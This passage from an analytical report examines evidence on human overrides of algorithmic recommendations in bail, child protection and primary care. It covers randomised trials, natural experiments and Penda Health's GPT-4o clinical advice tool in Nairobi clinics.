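They also looked for signs that judges pursued other aims anyway. Judges might care more about violence than about missed court dates, so the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society. With this weighting, 91% of judges did worse than the software, almost the same share as before. About a third of judges produced smaller racial gaps than the software among defendants with the same risk, but these tended to be the more accurate judges, which suggests they weren't giving up accuracy to treat racial groups more equally.

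Finally, a judge might favour a whole group, such as young people. That judge would look unskilled overall, but not when young defendants are compared only with each other. The researchers made such comparisons by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge. In every group, at least 74% of judges did worse than the software.

These checks make it unlikely that a preference for any of those groups, or for preventing the worst crimes, explains the result. They can't rule out aims that the data don't capture, such as sparing the mother in the example. Angelova and colleagues concede that if judges had such aims, they still did worse by the standard the law sets, but poor prediction may not have been the only reason. An office running a pilot therefore has to decide what its staff are supposed to achieve before it can call their overrides mistakes.

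### Exceptions in hiring and a fault in Allegheny County

Evidence from recruitment also counts against overrides. *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), by Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li, found that managers with high override rates ended up with worse hires overall, according to Angelova and colleagues' summary. This differs from the bail court, where frequent overriding did not go together with poor results. But Angelova and colleagues point out in their 2022 version that the hiring study can't quantify how the managers' discretion affected the accuracy of their decisions. Some of the overrides may have been good, and a limit on overrides would have prevented those too.

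Evidence from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is more favourable. Staff there decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which draws on county records to predict whether a child will be the subject of another report or enter foster care. It scores each prediction from 1 to 20, and staff see the highest score for any child in the report. If a child's foster-care score is 18 or more, staff need a supervisor's approval to close the report without an investigation.

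Some time after the launch, the county discovered that the tool had displayed wrong scores in some cases, mainly because live database queries wrongly returned zeros for some of the information the model used. The tool might have scored a family with four earlier reports as if it had none. The errors were often small, but they created a natural experiment. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova) compared the displayed scores with recalculated ones.

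Staff were less likely to follow the displayed score when it was wrong. When the fault made a score too low, they generally avoided leaving a risky case uninvestigated. They showed a slight tendency to defer to the tool when closing the report required a supervisor's approval, which supports the earlier advice to make accepting and rejecting equally easy.

Staff could have corrected these errors without noticing them. Someone who ignored the tool and relied on the caller's account would tend to agree with a correct score, because the account and the score would both reflect the child's situation, and to disagree with a wrong one. But staff decisions moved closer to the tool's assessments after the launch, so staff did not simply ignore it. They probably gave the score some weight and gave more weight to the rest of the file.

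This protected children from a faulty tool, but it doesn't show that staff improve on a working one. The study tests whether people depart from wrong scores, and people who do so can also reject many correct scores for bad reasons.

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared staff decisions at the same hotline with those the tool alone would have made. Under the tool alone, the share of Black children whose cases led to an investigation would have been 20 percentage points higher than the share of white children. With staff deciding, the gap was 9 points. The researchers note that a real difference in risk could justify some of the gap, so a smaller gap is not necessarily an improvement.

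The tool predicted its target outcomes better than staff did, but in interviews staff described trying to achieve something different. The objection that was fairly weak for bail judges is much stronger here. The law gave the judges a narrow aim that the researchers could measure, at least among released defendants. Another report within two years only roughly indicates whether a child needs help now, and a worker who closes a case that is later reported again has not necessarily made a mistake.

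### What makes an override better or worse

The judges faced a harder test than the hotline staff because their decisions were compared with those of a working algorithm, while the hotline staff were correcting one that used wrong data. The two groups also had different information. Hotline staff had the caller's account, and according to Cheng and colleagues, each caseworker assessed the report and made a recommendation before running the tool. The judges usually decided from the written report before the hearing. Hearings generally lasted less than five minutes, and the judges typically asked the defendant no questions.

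The bail study suggests that *private information*, which a person has and the software doesn't, helps some people and misleads others. Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into a low-skill group, who very probably did worse than the software, and a high-skill group containing everyone else. Both groups used the software's data in much the same way. For example, both were 13 to 15 points less likely to release someone on probation or parole than the risk score alone would imply.

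The researchers then trained a model on each group's past decisions, using only the data available to the software, so that it reproduced the group's usual habits. The high-skill judges did better than the model of their decisions, presumably because they also knew useful things that were not in the data. The low-skill judges did worse than their model, so they would have made better decisions by applying their own habits consistently.

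In the 2022 version, the researchers estimated that predictable habits accounted for only about 0.4 of the 2.4 points by which judges did worse than the software. Almost all the rest came from departures the data could not predict. Low-skill judges, for instance, were harder on defendants who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well.

Recent events also influenced the judges' decisions. After judges heard the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, low-skill judges' release rate for other, unrelated defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts, while high-skill judges' rate barely changed. Among all judges, the drop was 10 points for non-white defendants and less than 1 point for white defendants. The effect had disappeared by the fourth shift, which suggests that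 the judges were reacting to a vivid case rather than learning something lasting about risk. The misconduct rate did not detectably improve, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a change of several points.

Pressure can change how often people override recommendations without improving their choices. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. They returned to their usual practice soon afterwards, and misconduct changed little throughout. This fits McLaughlin and Spiess's model, in which a judge who fears blame for a bad release defers to advice to detain. An office that saw its override rate fall under such pressure might wrongly conclude that its staff had come to trust the software for good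 reasons.

The high-skill judges may have paid attention to more useful facts. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the high-skill ones reported giving more weight to mental health, drug use and ability to pay, and less to race. High-skill judges also more often released people on conditions such as drug treatment, while low-skill judges more often set money bail. The survey is small, so it offers only suggestive evidence, but a court can still act on it. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges to consider a defendant's finances before setting money bail, and adding the useful facts to the algorithm.

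Neither allowing all overrides nor banning them would have suited all 62 judges. A ban would have prevented the majority's mistakes, but also the best judges' improvements. It would be especially risky where the software's data can fail, as in Allegheny County, because staff couldn't limit the damage by rejecting wrong scores. An office can instead compare overrides with later outcomes for its staff as a group, and preferably also run a randomised trial, as the next section explains.

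### Training software on overrides

Singh and colleagues propose training clinical software on doctors' overrides. They borrow the idea from *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which uses people's choices between answers to adjust a language model to their preferences. A doctor who rejects a recommended drug and prescribes another has also chosen between two options. This choice should be more informative than most, because the doctor is an expert, the decision has real consequences, and the software can later receive data on the patient's outcome.

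Their method gives more weight to overrides by clinicians who are good at the kind of treatment in question. The probability of an override is 1/(1 + e^(*βd*)), where *d* is how much better the recommended treatment truly is than the alternative, and *β* is a number that rises with the clinician's capability. If *d* is 1, a capable clinician with a *β* of 2 will override the recommendation 12% of the time, and a less capable one with a *β* of 0.2 will override it 45% of the time. An override by the capable clinician is therefore strong evidence that the recommendation was wrong, while one by the less capable clinician is very weak evidence.

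The bail study supports this emphasis on skill. If 90% of decision-makers do worse than the software when they override it, software that learned equally from everyone would mostly learn from mistakes. But the study also shows that skilled people are hard to identify, since about 600 cases per judge were generally not enough. Singh and colleagues expect more data in chronic illness care, where a clinician with 200 patients may respond to hundreds of recommendations a week and see the results over months. Still, a thousand decisions about the same 200 patients provide less information than a thousand decisions that each concern a different patient.

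The formula also assumes that lack of skill makes people erratic, so as long as *β* is positive, it predicts that even the least capable clinician will override a good recommendation less than half the time. Yet in Singh and colleagues' heart-failure example, most of the doctors declined a good drug for lack of skill. Using the formula alone, the software would rate the drug as the worse choice. The proposal therefore depends heavily on inferring the reasons for overrides correctly, because the method has to identify those caused by lack of skill and use them to estimate the doctors' capability without changing its rating of the drug.

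Even knowing exactly who is skilled might not be enough to improve the software by training it on their decisions. Angelova and colleagues came close to testing this when they trained models on bail judges' decisions. The model of the high-skill judges did slightly worse than the original software, and no better than the model of the low-skill judges. The high-skill judges' advantage came from facts that were missing from the data, so a model could not learn it from their decisions. Adding more facts from the written reports improved the model of the high-skill judges a little, though the estimate was imprecise. The study covered bail, not medicine, and its models learned from all decisions, not only from overrides. But the result suggests that a hospital would gain more from recording what the doctor knew than from recording only what the doctor chose. Singh and colleagues' scheme allows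 for this. If a doctor knew something that the software didn't, that kind of information would be added to the software's inputs.

Payment can also distort doctors' choices. Singh and colleagues describe a doctor who is paid for each service and refers a patient to a cardiologist instead of starting the recommended drug. The referral brings in money and reduces the doctor's risk of blame. Software trained on many such overrides could learn to recommend referrals that patients don't need. Singh and colleagues propose including the payment arrangement in the model and training it where organisations earn more when patients do well. An acceptance can also mislead, and they consider it nearly uninformative when it comes from a clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations.

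The Allegheny fault suggests that it is safer to use overrides to look for errors than to retrain the tool on them. If analysts had noticed that staff kept rejecting low scores for families with long histories, they could have checked the data and found the false zeros. Retraining the tool on those overrides could have made matters worse, because it might have learned to give higher scores to families recorded as having zero earlier reports, including those that really had none.

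## How can a pilot show whether recommendations improve outcomes?

An override log records what staff did with the software's advice, but not what they would have decided without it. To learn whether the advice improves decisions, an organisation needs a *comparison group* of similar cases that staff decide in the same period without seeing the recommendation. Amsterdam's pilot had none, so nobody could tell whether Smart Check did better than the caseworkers it replaced. Even with a comparison group, the organisation can observe only some of the results.

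### The outcomes nobody sees

Selective labels made the 62 bail judges hard to assess, because nobody learns whether a detained defendant would have come back to court. The problem also arises outside the courts. As Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) point out in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, a bank sees whether people repay only if it lends to them, and a hospital may see certain outcomes only in the patients it treats. Liu and colleagues warn that using only recorded outcomes can overstate accuracy where it matters most, for instance if the people who were denied bail would not have offended.

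Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants, and 14 of them offend before trial. The court can count those 14 mistakes, but it can't know how many of the 30 detained defendants would not have offended, so the judge made between 14 and 44 mistakes. Counting only the mistakes among released people would reward excessive caution, since a judge could get a nearly perfect record by releasing only the ten safest defendants.

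The outcomes of released people cannot always fill this gap, because detained people with similar records might have behaved differently. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) explain why in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges. Judges also act on private information, such as signs of remorse, so two defendants with identical records may differ in the respect that led the judge to detain one of them.

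### How a lottery gets round the gap

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows that a court can measure how advice affects a judge's error rate without learning what the detained people would have done if released. Under *randomised provision*, the software makes a recommendation in every case, but the judge sees it only in cases chosen at random. The judge still makes every decision, so a court can use this method even where the law forbids software to decide.

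The judge can make two kinds of error. One is to release someone who then offends. The other is to demand bail from someone who would have behaved well if released without it. Among all the defendants in one arm of the trial, let

- *b* be the share whom the judge released and who offended,
- *g* be the share whom the judge released and who behaved well,
- *u* be the share from whom the judge demanded bail unnecessarily.

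The court can count *b* and *g* but not *u*. However, *g* + *u* is the share of all defendants who would behave well if released. A lottery divides defendants without regard to how they would behave, so this share is the same in both arms, apart from chance. If 1 marks the arm with advice and 0 the arm without it, then

*g*₁ + *u*₁ = *g*₀ + *u*₀, and therefore *u*₁ − *u*₀ = *g*₀ − *g*₁.

In other words, if the judge releases one more person who behaves well, there must be one fewer unnecessary demand for bail. The error rate in each arm is *b* + *u*, so the change in the error rate is

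(*b*₁ + *u*₁) − (*b*₀ + *u*₀) = (*b*₁ − *b*₀) − (*g*₁ − *g*₀).

Everything on the right concerns people whom the judge released, so the court can calculate it. The following invented trial has 1,000 defendants in each arm. The last two rows try out different guesses about the number the court can't observe:

| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Released and offended | 140 | 115 |
| Released and behaved well | 560 | 565 |
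| Unnecessary bail, if 750 of the 1,000 would behave well | 190 | 185 |
| Unnecessary bail, if 800 of the 1,000 would behave well | 240 | 235 |

On the first guess, total errors fall from 330 to 300, and on the second from 380 to 350. The court can't tell which totals are right, but the advice prevents 30 errors either way.

The two kinds of error need not count equally. If an unnecessary demand for bail is *w* times as bad as a bad release, the change in harm is (*b*₁ − *b*₀) − *w*(*g*₁ − *g*₀). Suppose the advice had instead made the judge stricter, with 20 fewer bad releases and 30 more unnecessary demands for bail. This would reduce harm only if *w* is below two thirds. The court has to choose *w* itself, preferably before it sees the trial's results.

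Even with a lottery, outcomes can differ between the arms by chance. In the table's example, if the advice had no effect, a difference of at least 30 errors in either direction would still occur about one time in three. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of that size, the court would need nearly 9,000 cases in each arm, or somewhat fewer if it adjusted for what it knows about the defendants.

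### What has to be true for this to work

Staff must not be able to choose which cases get the advice. If clerks could print the report whenever a case looked difficult, the arms would contain different kinds of defendants and *g* + *u* would no longer cancel. Every case must also have some chance of being assigned to either arm.

The advice must affect the outcome only through the decision. If a judge tells a defendant that the software classified him as dangerous, he might behave differently after release, and outcomes in the trial arms would then differ for a reason other than the judge's choices. In the Wisconsin trial that Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed, the prosecution and defence could also see the report, so a defence lawyer could have mentioned it to a client. In a later Utah trial of the same software, judges decided from files, without a hearing, so defendants had no way of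 knowing what the judge had read (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026, *Triage Score*).

The method also assumes that advice in one case doesn't influence the decision in another. This can be false, because long use of a tool may change how people decide without it. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Wisconsin data to simulate how much judges' reactions to an experiment's design could distort its results.

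Repeat arrests also make outcomes harder to compare. *Longitudinal Causal Inference with Selective Eligibility* (2024) reports that 968 of the 4,445 people arrested in the Wisconsin trial had at least two cases. Because the court randomized each case separately, the judge might see a person's score for one case but not the next. If the first assignment affected whether someone was arrested again, it also affected who appeared in the later data. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore used only first arrests. The Utah researchers randomized each defendant once and kept them in the same group for later arrests.

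### Dane County's bail trial

The Wisconsin trial, in Dane County, tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The PSA uses a defendant's age and criminal history to score the risks of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a violent one. A local formula then turns the scores into a recommendation of cash bail or a *signature bond*, which lets the defendant leave without paying.

Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 284 of 943 cases (30%) when the judge did not see it and in 232 of 948 cases (24.5%) when the judge did, so the advice had some influence. But it did not significantly change the overall error rate, or the rate of either type of error, for missed court dates, new crimes or violent crimes. The data covered only one judge, and a trial with fewer than 1,000 cases in each arm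 could easily miss a modest improvement.

The trial had no arm in which the software decided alone, but the researchers could estimate a range for its performance. Where the judge and the software agreed, they made the same errors. Where the software recommended bail and the judge released the defendant, the court saw how the defendant behaved. The outcome was missing only where the judge required bail against the software's recommendation, in 9% of cases without the advice and 7% with it. Even on the assumptions most favourable to the software about how these people would have behaved, it made more errors than the judge in predicting violent crime. In particular, it would have required bail from more people who would have behaved well. A large language model available in 2024 also did worse than the judge.

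This doesn't necessarily contradict Angelova and colleagues' finding that 90% of bail judges did worse than software. They compared judges and software at the same release rate, whereas Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA's recommendations as they stood, including the cut-off. The PSA recommended bail for 36% of defendants, while the judge required it from 25% without the advice. Software can rank people well and still make many errors if its cut-off is too strict.

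Griffin, Danser and colleagues published the final results in January 2024 in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. They again found modest changes in decisions. Among defendants with the second-highest score for new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the report was available and 58% when it was not. But 28% of defendants in the group with the report committed a new crime, compared with 27% in the group without it, a difference well within chance. Missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either. Griffin and colleagues conclude that the tool had no effect, good or bad, although a result like this can't rule out a small one.

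They offer two tentative explanations. People with high PSA scores missed court only slightly more often than people with low ones, so the court may have learned little from the scores. Bail may also have made little difference, since they estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave after a signature bond but not if they had to post bail.

Error rates don't show whether decisions prevent crime. If someone would commit a crime with or without bail, demanding bail counts as a correct decision even though it prevents nothing, so software could make a judge more accurate without preventing any crimes. A court can check for this by comparing the total number of crimes in each arm of the pilot, which doesn't require knowing what anyone would have done under a different decision. But the total can also mislead, because a court that jailed everyone would reduce crime however bad its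 individual decisions were. A pilot therefore needs to report outcomes, errors and the number of people detained.

Imai and colleagues propose to evaluate a bail decision by its effect on the person's behavior. They would separate people whom bail would deter from those who would behave well anyway, those who would offend anyway, and those whom bail would make worse. The lottery alone is not enough for this, because the researchers must also assume that they know everything relevant that the judge knew. That assumption is plausible in Utah, where they obtained the files the judges read, but it would be much less plausible if the judges had decided after a hearing.

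### The same software in Utah

The Utah trial covered 9,855 first arrests in four counties. Without the report, judges there demanded bail against the PSA's recommendation in 53% of all cases, compared with 9% in Dane County. With the report, they did so in 46%.

Imai and colleagues' figures are detailed enough to apply the formula roughly. Without the report, judges released 183 of every 1,000 defendants without bail, and about 22 of these were arrested again within two years. With the report, they released 236, and about 30 were arrested again. That is about 8 more bad releases but about 45 fewer unnecessary demands for bail, so total errors fell by more than 35 per 1,000. The report was an improvement if an unnecessary demand for bail is at least a fifth as bad as a bad release.

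The recommendations probably made the judges more lenient without making them better at identifying which defendants would be arrested again. About 16% of the additional people they released were arrested again, roughly the same as among all defendants in the trial, although the margin of error is wide. When most defendants would behave well, almost any push towards release reduces errors, if needlessly demanding bail counts the same as wrongly releasing someone. A court could have achieved much the same result by telling its judges to demand bail less often.

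### A trial in child protection

The most encouraging trial comes from a large county in Colorado, where teams of about five staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) tested a tool similar to Allegheny County's. The tool scores each child's risk of entering foster care within two years. The score summarises the family's history with the agency and does not reflect the new allegation.

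From November 2020 to March 2022, a lottery decided for each household whether the team could see the scores. The trial included 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. When the scores were hidden, the team held its usual discussion with the same files. Staff could ignore the tool, but according to their notes, they consulted it in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available. Grimon and Mills compared all the children in each group, including those whose scores nobody consulted, so the results measure the effect of offering the tool.

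Children in the arm without scores had 16.6 hospital admissions for injuries per 100 children, and offering the scores reduced this by about 3.4, or 21%. If the tool had no effect, a difference this large in either direction would arise about 7% of the time. The plausible effects range from a 43% reduction to a 2% increase. All six hospital measures the researchers chose in advance moved in the right direction, and an index combining them improved slightly, by an amount chance would produce about 5% of the time.

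This evidence is good but not overwhelming. The researchers had specified the six measures beforehand but not how to combine them. When they counted separate hospital visits instead, the reduction was 13% and chance was a somewhat more likely explanation. The most dramatic result, a 60% fall in the number of children with extremely high harm scores, came from an analysis that was not planned in advance. In the tool's favor, it was temporarily unavailable when staff tried to use it for 11% of the children in the arm with scores, and these children did no better than the comparison group, as one would expect if seeing the scores caused the improvement.

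When teams had the scores, they investigated more of the children who later came to harm and fewer of those who stayed healthy. The total number of investigations did not rise. The share of families investigated hardly varied with the score in either arm, so staff were not simply investigating the families with high scores.

Grimon and Mills think the score saved staff from having to piece together a family's history, so they could concentrate on the new allegation. In the notes, teams with the scores discussed more of what the score left out, such as who lived in the home and what had changed. The gains were also concentrated in complicated cases. Both findings fit this explanation, although the trial did not test it separately. If this explanation is right, a log that tracked only whether staff followed high scores would have made the tool look useless.

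### Why hospital records were a better measure

The agency's own later decisions, such as foster care placements, would have been a weak test of whether the tool improved outcomes for children. The more homes investigators visit, the more neglect they are likely to record, even if children are no worse off, and the agency learns little about families that staff decide not to visit. The tool was also trained to predict foster care, so a test based on foster care would partly measure whether the agency was repeating its past decisions.

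Hospitals recorded injuries whether or not the agency had investigated the family, which largely avoids the selective labels problem. Hospital staff took no part in the screening decisions and had no reason to confirm a score. Grimon and Mills obtained statewide records, so they could follow families who had moved to another county. They left out the first 30 days after each report because an investigation can itself lead to a medical examination.

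Hospital records have weaknesses too. Many injuries are accidents, much abuse never leads to a hospital visit, and doctors rarely record maltreatment as a diagnosis. Parents who fear the agency might also avoid hospitals, which would look like an improvement. But the tool did not noticeably reduce visits for less urgent problems, where such avoidance would probably show first.

The agency's own data did not clearly confirm the improvement. New reports about the same children fell by only 5%, which chance could easily explain. The trial was too small to support firm conclusions about foster care. Reports from the police, which investigators confirm relatively often, fell by 12.5%, while those from schools rose by 7.6%, but neither change was statistically significant. Grimon and Mills argue that new reports are a noisy measure because they depend on who comes into contact with a family. That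 is plausible, but it means that the case for the tool depends heavily on one set of records.

### Which children benefited?

The results for particular groups are much less certain. Black, Hispanic, poorer and female children had worse hospital outcomes in the comparison group, and the gaps were 50–80% smaller when staff had the scores, but none of these reductions was statistically significant. An earlier version of the study reported strong evidence for the reductions taken together, but the researchers later traced that result to an error in how a statistical command handled their variables.

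Agency contact seemed to change even more for Black children. Staff without the tool were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-median scores than other children with similar scores. With the tool, the difference largely disappeared. But only 170 children in the trial were Black, and one of the groups in this comparison included only 23 of them, which gives a margin of error of about 20 points in each direction on any percentage for that group. The result justifies running a trial in a county with more Black families, but it is too uncertain to promise that the tool will reduce racial gaps there.

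### What can be learned without a lottery

Many organisations introduce software for everyone at once, so researchers have to look for a comparison group afterwards. The best-studied example is Allegheny County, which has used its child-protection tool since 2016.

The simplest method compares the periods before and after the launch. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) compared about 31,000 children from before the tool's launch with 34,000 from after it, allowing for earlier trends. After the launch, a larger share of investigations led to further action or a new report within 60 days, though some of this gain faded. Slightly more of the children whom staff decided not to investigate may have been reported again.

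The county had changed other rules at the same time. Previously, a report about any child under seven required at least a home visit, and the new rule lowered the age to under four. The increase in apparently missed cases was concentrated among children aged four to six, which suggests that the new rule may have caused it. As in Amsterdam, researchers can't separate the effects of the changes with confidence. In a randomised trial, both arms would have faced the new rule. Dane County moved its first hearings to an earlier time while it was developing its research, according to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review*. If a change like that happens during a randomised trial, it affects both arms, so they can still be compared.

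A *difference-in-differences* design measures the change in a group the tool could affect and subtracts the change in a group it could not. For example, state law requires Allegheny County to investigate certain allegations whatever score the tool gives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gap between Black and white children in foster-care placements shrinks by 3 percentage points among reports where staff use the score and by 1 point among reports they must always investigate. The tool could not have caused the 1-point change, so its estimated effect is a 2-point reduction in the gap.

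Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2024), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, used this method and estimated that the tool reduced the gap by about 1.7 points, or nearly half. They also estimated that the racial gap in investigations fell by 31%. The method assumes that, without the tool, the gap would have changed equally in both kinds of report. Nobody can verify this, and reports of abuse may well follow different trends from reports of neglect. Two of the three researchers disclose that they had built the tool.

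Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's results seem to show the opposite. They found that the tool's launch halted a decline in investigations, and that this effect was larger for Black children, which by itself would widen the gap. The two studies cover different years and use different methods to guess what would have happened without the tool. One extends earlier trends, while the other compares changes between groups. A lottery would have provided an observed comparison group in place of both guesses.

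Researchers can also compare cases on either side of a cut-off, as Albright did in Kentucky. In Allegheny County, they could compare families just below and just above the score that makes an investigation the default. This method works best with the detailed risk estimate behind the score, because even neighbouring scores on a 20-point scale can differ noticeably in risk. It measures the effect of the default on families near the cut-off, but provides little evidence about how the score affects everyone else.

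Sometimes a system fault makes it possible to compare decisions made with and without a recommendation. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a county in the western United States whose case system could display a risk score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. They compared how decisions in the two sessions changed once the score became available. With the score, staff investigated somewhat fewer low-risk reports and assigned more of the others to a gentler track. The effects were small and faded over time. This comparison is close to a lottery if nothing else changed differently between mornings and afternoons, an assumption that a lottery would not require.

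Studies without random assignment have generally reported better results for risk scores in court. After Mecklenburg County in North Carolina adopted the PSA along with other reforms, it released more defendants with no rise in missed hearings or new charges, according to MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an analysis of 22 observational studies that linked risk assessment to less imprisonment and less reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. The randomised Dane County trial found neither benefit. Differences between the places and reforms may explain part of this contrast. But organisations tend to adopt software when they are already trying to improve, and a before-and-after study can easily attribute the effects of their other efforts to the software.

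### Is it fair to withhold the advice?

One objection to a lottery is that some people's cases go without a tool that might help them. In Colorado, if the 21% reduction in injuries was real, also offering the scores for the roughly 2,300 children in the comparison group could have prevented about 80 hospital admissions.

Nobody knew beforehand that the tool would help, and it might have made things worse. The hydronephrosis model in Toronto had looked excellent on old scans and then marked every kidney as obstructed. When it is unclear whether advice helps or harms, the people who receive it also bear a risk, and a lottery gives neither group a known advantage. The Colorado families without scores still got the agency's usual service, from staff who could look up nearly all the same information. The objection to withholding scores would be much stronger if the comparison group had lost something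 already known to work.

Scarcity can also justify a lottery. *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (2025) describes a programme in Johnson County that could offer mental health support to 100 people a month, out of about 27,000 who had recently been in jail. Almost everyone would have gone without support anyway, so the lottery took little from the comparison group. This argument is weaker for most recommendation software, because showing one more score costs almost nothing. It applies better when training or technical support is scarce and the organisation cannot equip every office at once. An organisation that introduces software in stages anyway, as clinics in Kenya did, can use a lottery to decide who goes first.

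Giving everyone the advice early does not avoid the ethical problem. Dane County provided the PSA report for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020, according to the memo *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019). The final results came four years later and showed no benefit. In the meantime the county had no comparison group among new cases, so it could not have noticed if the tool had started doing harm. Colorado also extended its tool to every family when its trial ended, and hospital records later gave the agency a reason to keep it.

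## What did a staged rollout in Kenyan clinics find?

Penda Health, a social enterprise with 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, introduced AI Consult, software that comments on a clinician's work during the visit, and studied it at several stages. Most of Penda's patients see a *clinical officer*, who has three years of training and a year's internship and can diagnose and prescribe without a doctor. AI Consult sends the clinician's notes, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's large language model GPT-4o. The model returns advice on the patient's history, tests, diagnosis and treatment, and the clinician can reject this advice.

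### Advice on request

In the first version, launched in February 2024, clinicians clicked a button when they wanted advice. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that clinicians' use of the button rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, reported about 60%, perhaps because use kept growing after those eight months.

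Clinicians seemed to like the tool. They rated 31% of its responses, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive. But in interviews they described skipping it when a case looked familiar. This is a weakness in a tool meant to catch mistakes, because a clinician who wrongly thinks a case is simple sees no reason to consult it. Obong’o and colleagues therefore recommend that designers look for alternatives to advice on request.

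Penda's quality team audited 100 random cases from the early months. It rated 85 responses as good or outstanding and 14 as neutral, and could not judge one because the notes lacked detail. It found no harmful advice. But a panel of Kenyan physicians later reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 and judged the advice potentially harmful in 115 of them, or 7.8%, according to *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). Inappropriate medication was the most common problem.

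This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If 7.8% of responses were harmful, an audit of about 100 would include no harmful ones only about once in 3,000 attempts. The two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards, and the physicians' standard may have been strict. One reviewer contributed 10 of the 37 cases the panel classed as major concerns, and a later audit found that many of the 37 were matters of judgement. But Penda's team was also checking its own organisation's product, which is a good reason for outsiders to repeat such an audit before wider use.

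The panel found that 58% of the harmful advice was at least partly reflected in the clinician's final notes. Among visits where the original notes contained a risk, helpful advice reduced it in only 22%. This comparison probably exaggerates how much more readily clinicians followed harmful advice, because most of the major concerns were omissions, such as the tool endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. Clinicians could "follow" that advice without changing their plan, but they had to change it to follow helpful advice.

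### Advice that arrives in time

In January 2025 Penda replaced the button with a version that runs in the background. Each time the clinician finishes one part of the record and moves to the next, the software checks the notes so far and returns a colour:

- Green means no concerns and appears as a check mark.
- Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a bell, which the clinician may open or ignore.
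- Red means a serious concern and opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though the clinician can still leave the decision unchanged.

Penda added the green mark after tests in which clinicians waited in case a warning was coming. It also decided that missing vital signs deserved a red. The early version also gave reds for gaps in the patient's history that its clinicians would not normally fill, so Penda relaxed that rule.

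The most important design decision was when to run the check. Penda first considered running it only when the clinician sent the patient on to the laboratory or pharmacy. In tests, clinicians had often explained the next steps to the patient by then and were uncomfortable taking them back. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the visit, so a patient might already be collecting a medicine when the warning about it appeared. Penda moved the checks earlier and coached clinicians to write their notes during the visit.

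Advice that comes too late is hard to accept. When a clinician rejects it for that reason, the override log should record "already decided" rather than disagreement with the software.

### The first month

On 30 January 2025 Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the software ran silently and stored its output. February was an *induction period*, in which clinicians got used to the tool and Penda kept adjusting it.

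Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the last check of some part of the record was still red. At the start, this share was about 35–40% in both groups, so displaying the warnings had made little difference. This was partly because the system slowed down when many clinics used it at once, so the advice often came late, as staff found when they watched clinicians at work. Penda rebuilt the system to respond in under three seconds on average. A silent trial in all the clinics would have put the same load on the system, so it could have exposed this fault before anyone depended on the warnings.

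One infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died during the induction period after the software issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and a reassessment of the child's breathing. The alerts were not yet reliably visible, and the system did not record whether clinicians acknowledged them, so Penda could not tell whether the clinician had seen them. In the comparison group, a young adult with chest pain died after the software produced red alerts about the patient's heart and lungs without showing them to the clinician. Penda's reviewers considered both deaths potentially preventable if clinicians had seen and followed the alerts.

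From March, Penda pushed clinicians to use the tool. Colleagues at each clinic explained its strengths and limits, and managers told clinicians their left-in-red rate and how it compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed near 40% among the others. But the policy also gave clinicians a reason to clear a red whether or not they agreed with it. They could sometimes do this by adding a line to the notes, so the lower rate alone is not evidence that patients got better care.

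### Fewer errors in the notes

Penda and OpenAI compared the two groups to find out whether care had improved. OpenAI funded the study, selected the physicians who rated the visits, and took part in the analysis and reporting. The study reports a total of 39,849 visits, but its group sizes add up to 39,579. The group with the tool has 20,589 visits in the paper and 20,859 in OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), so someone probably swapped two digits. The error is too small to matter for the results.

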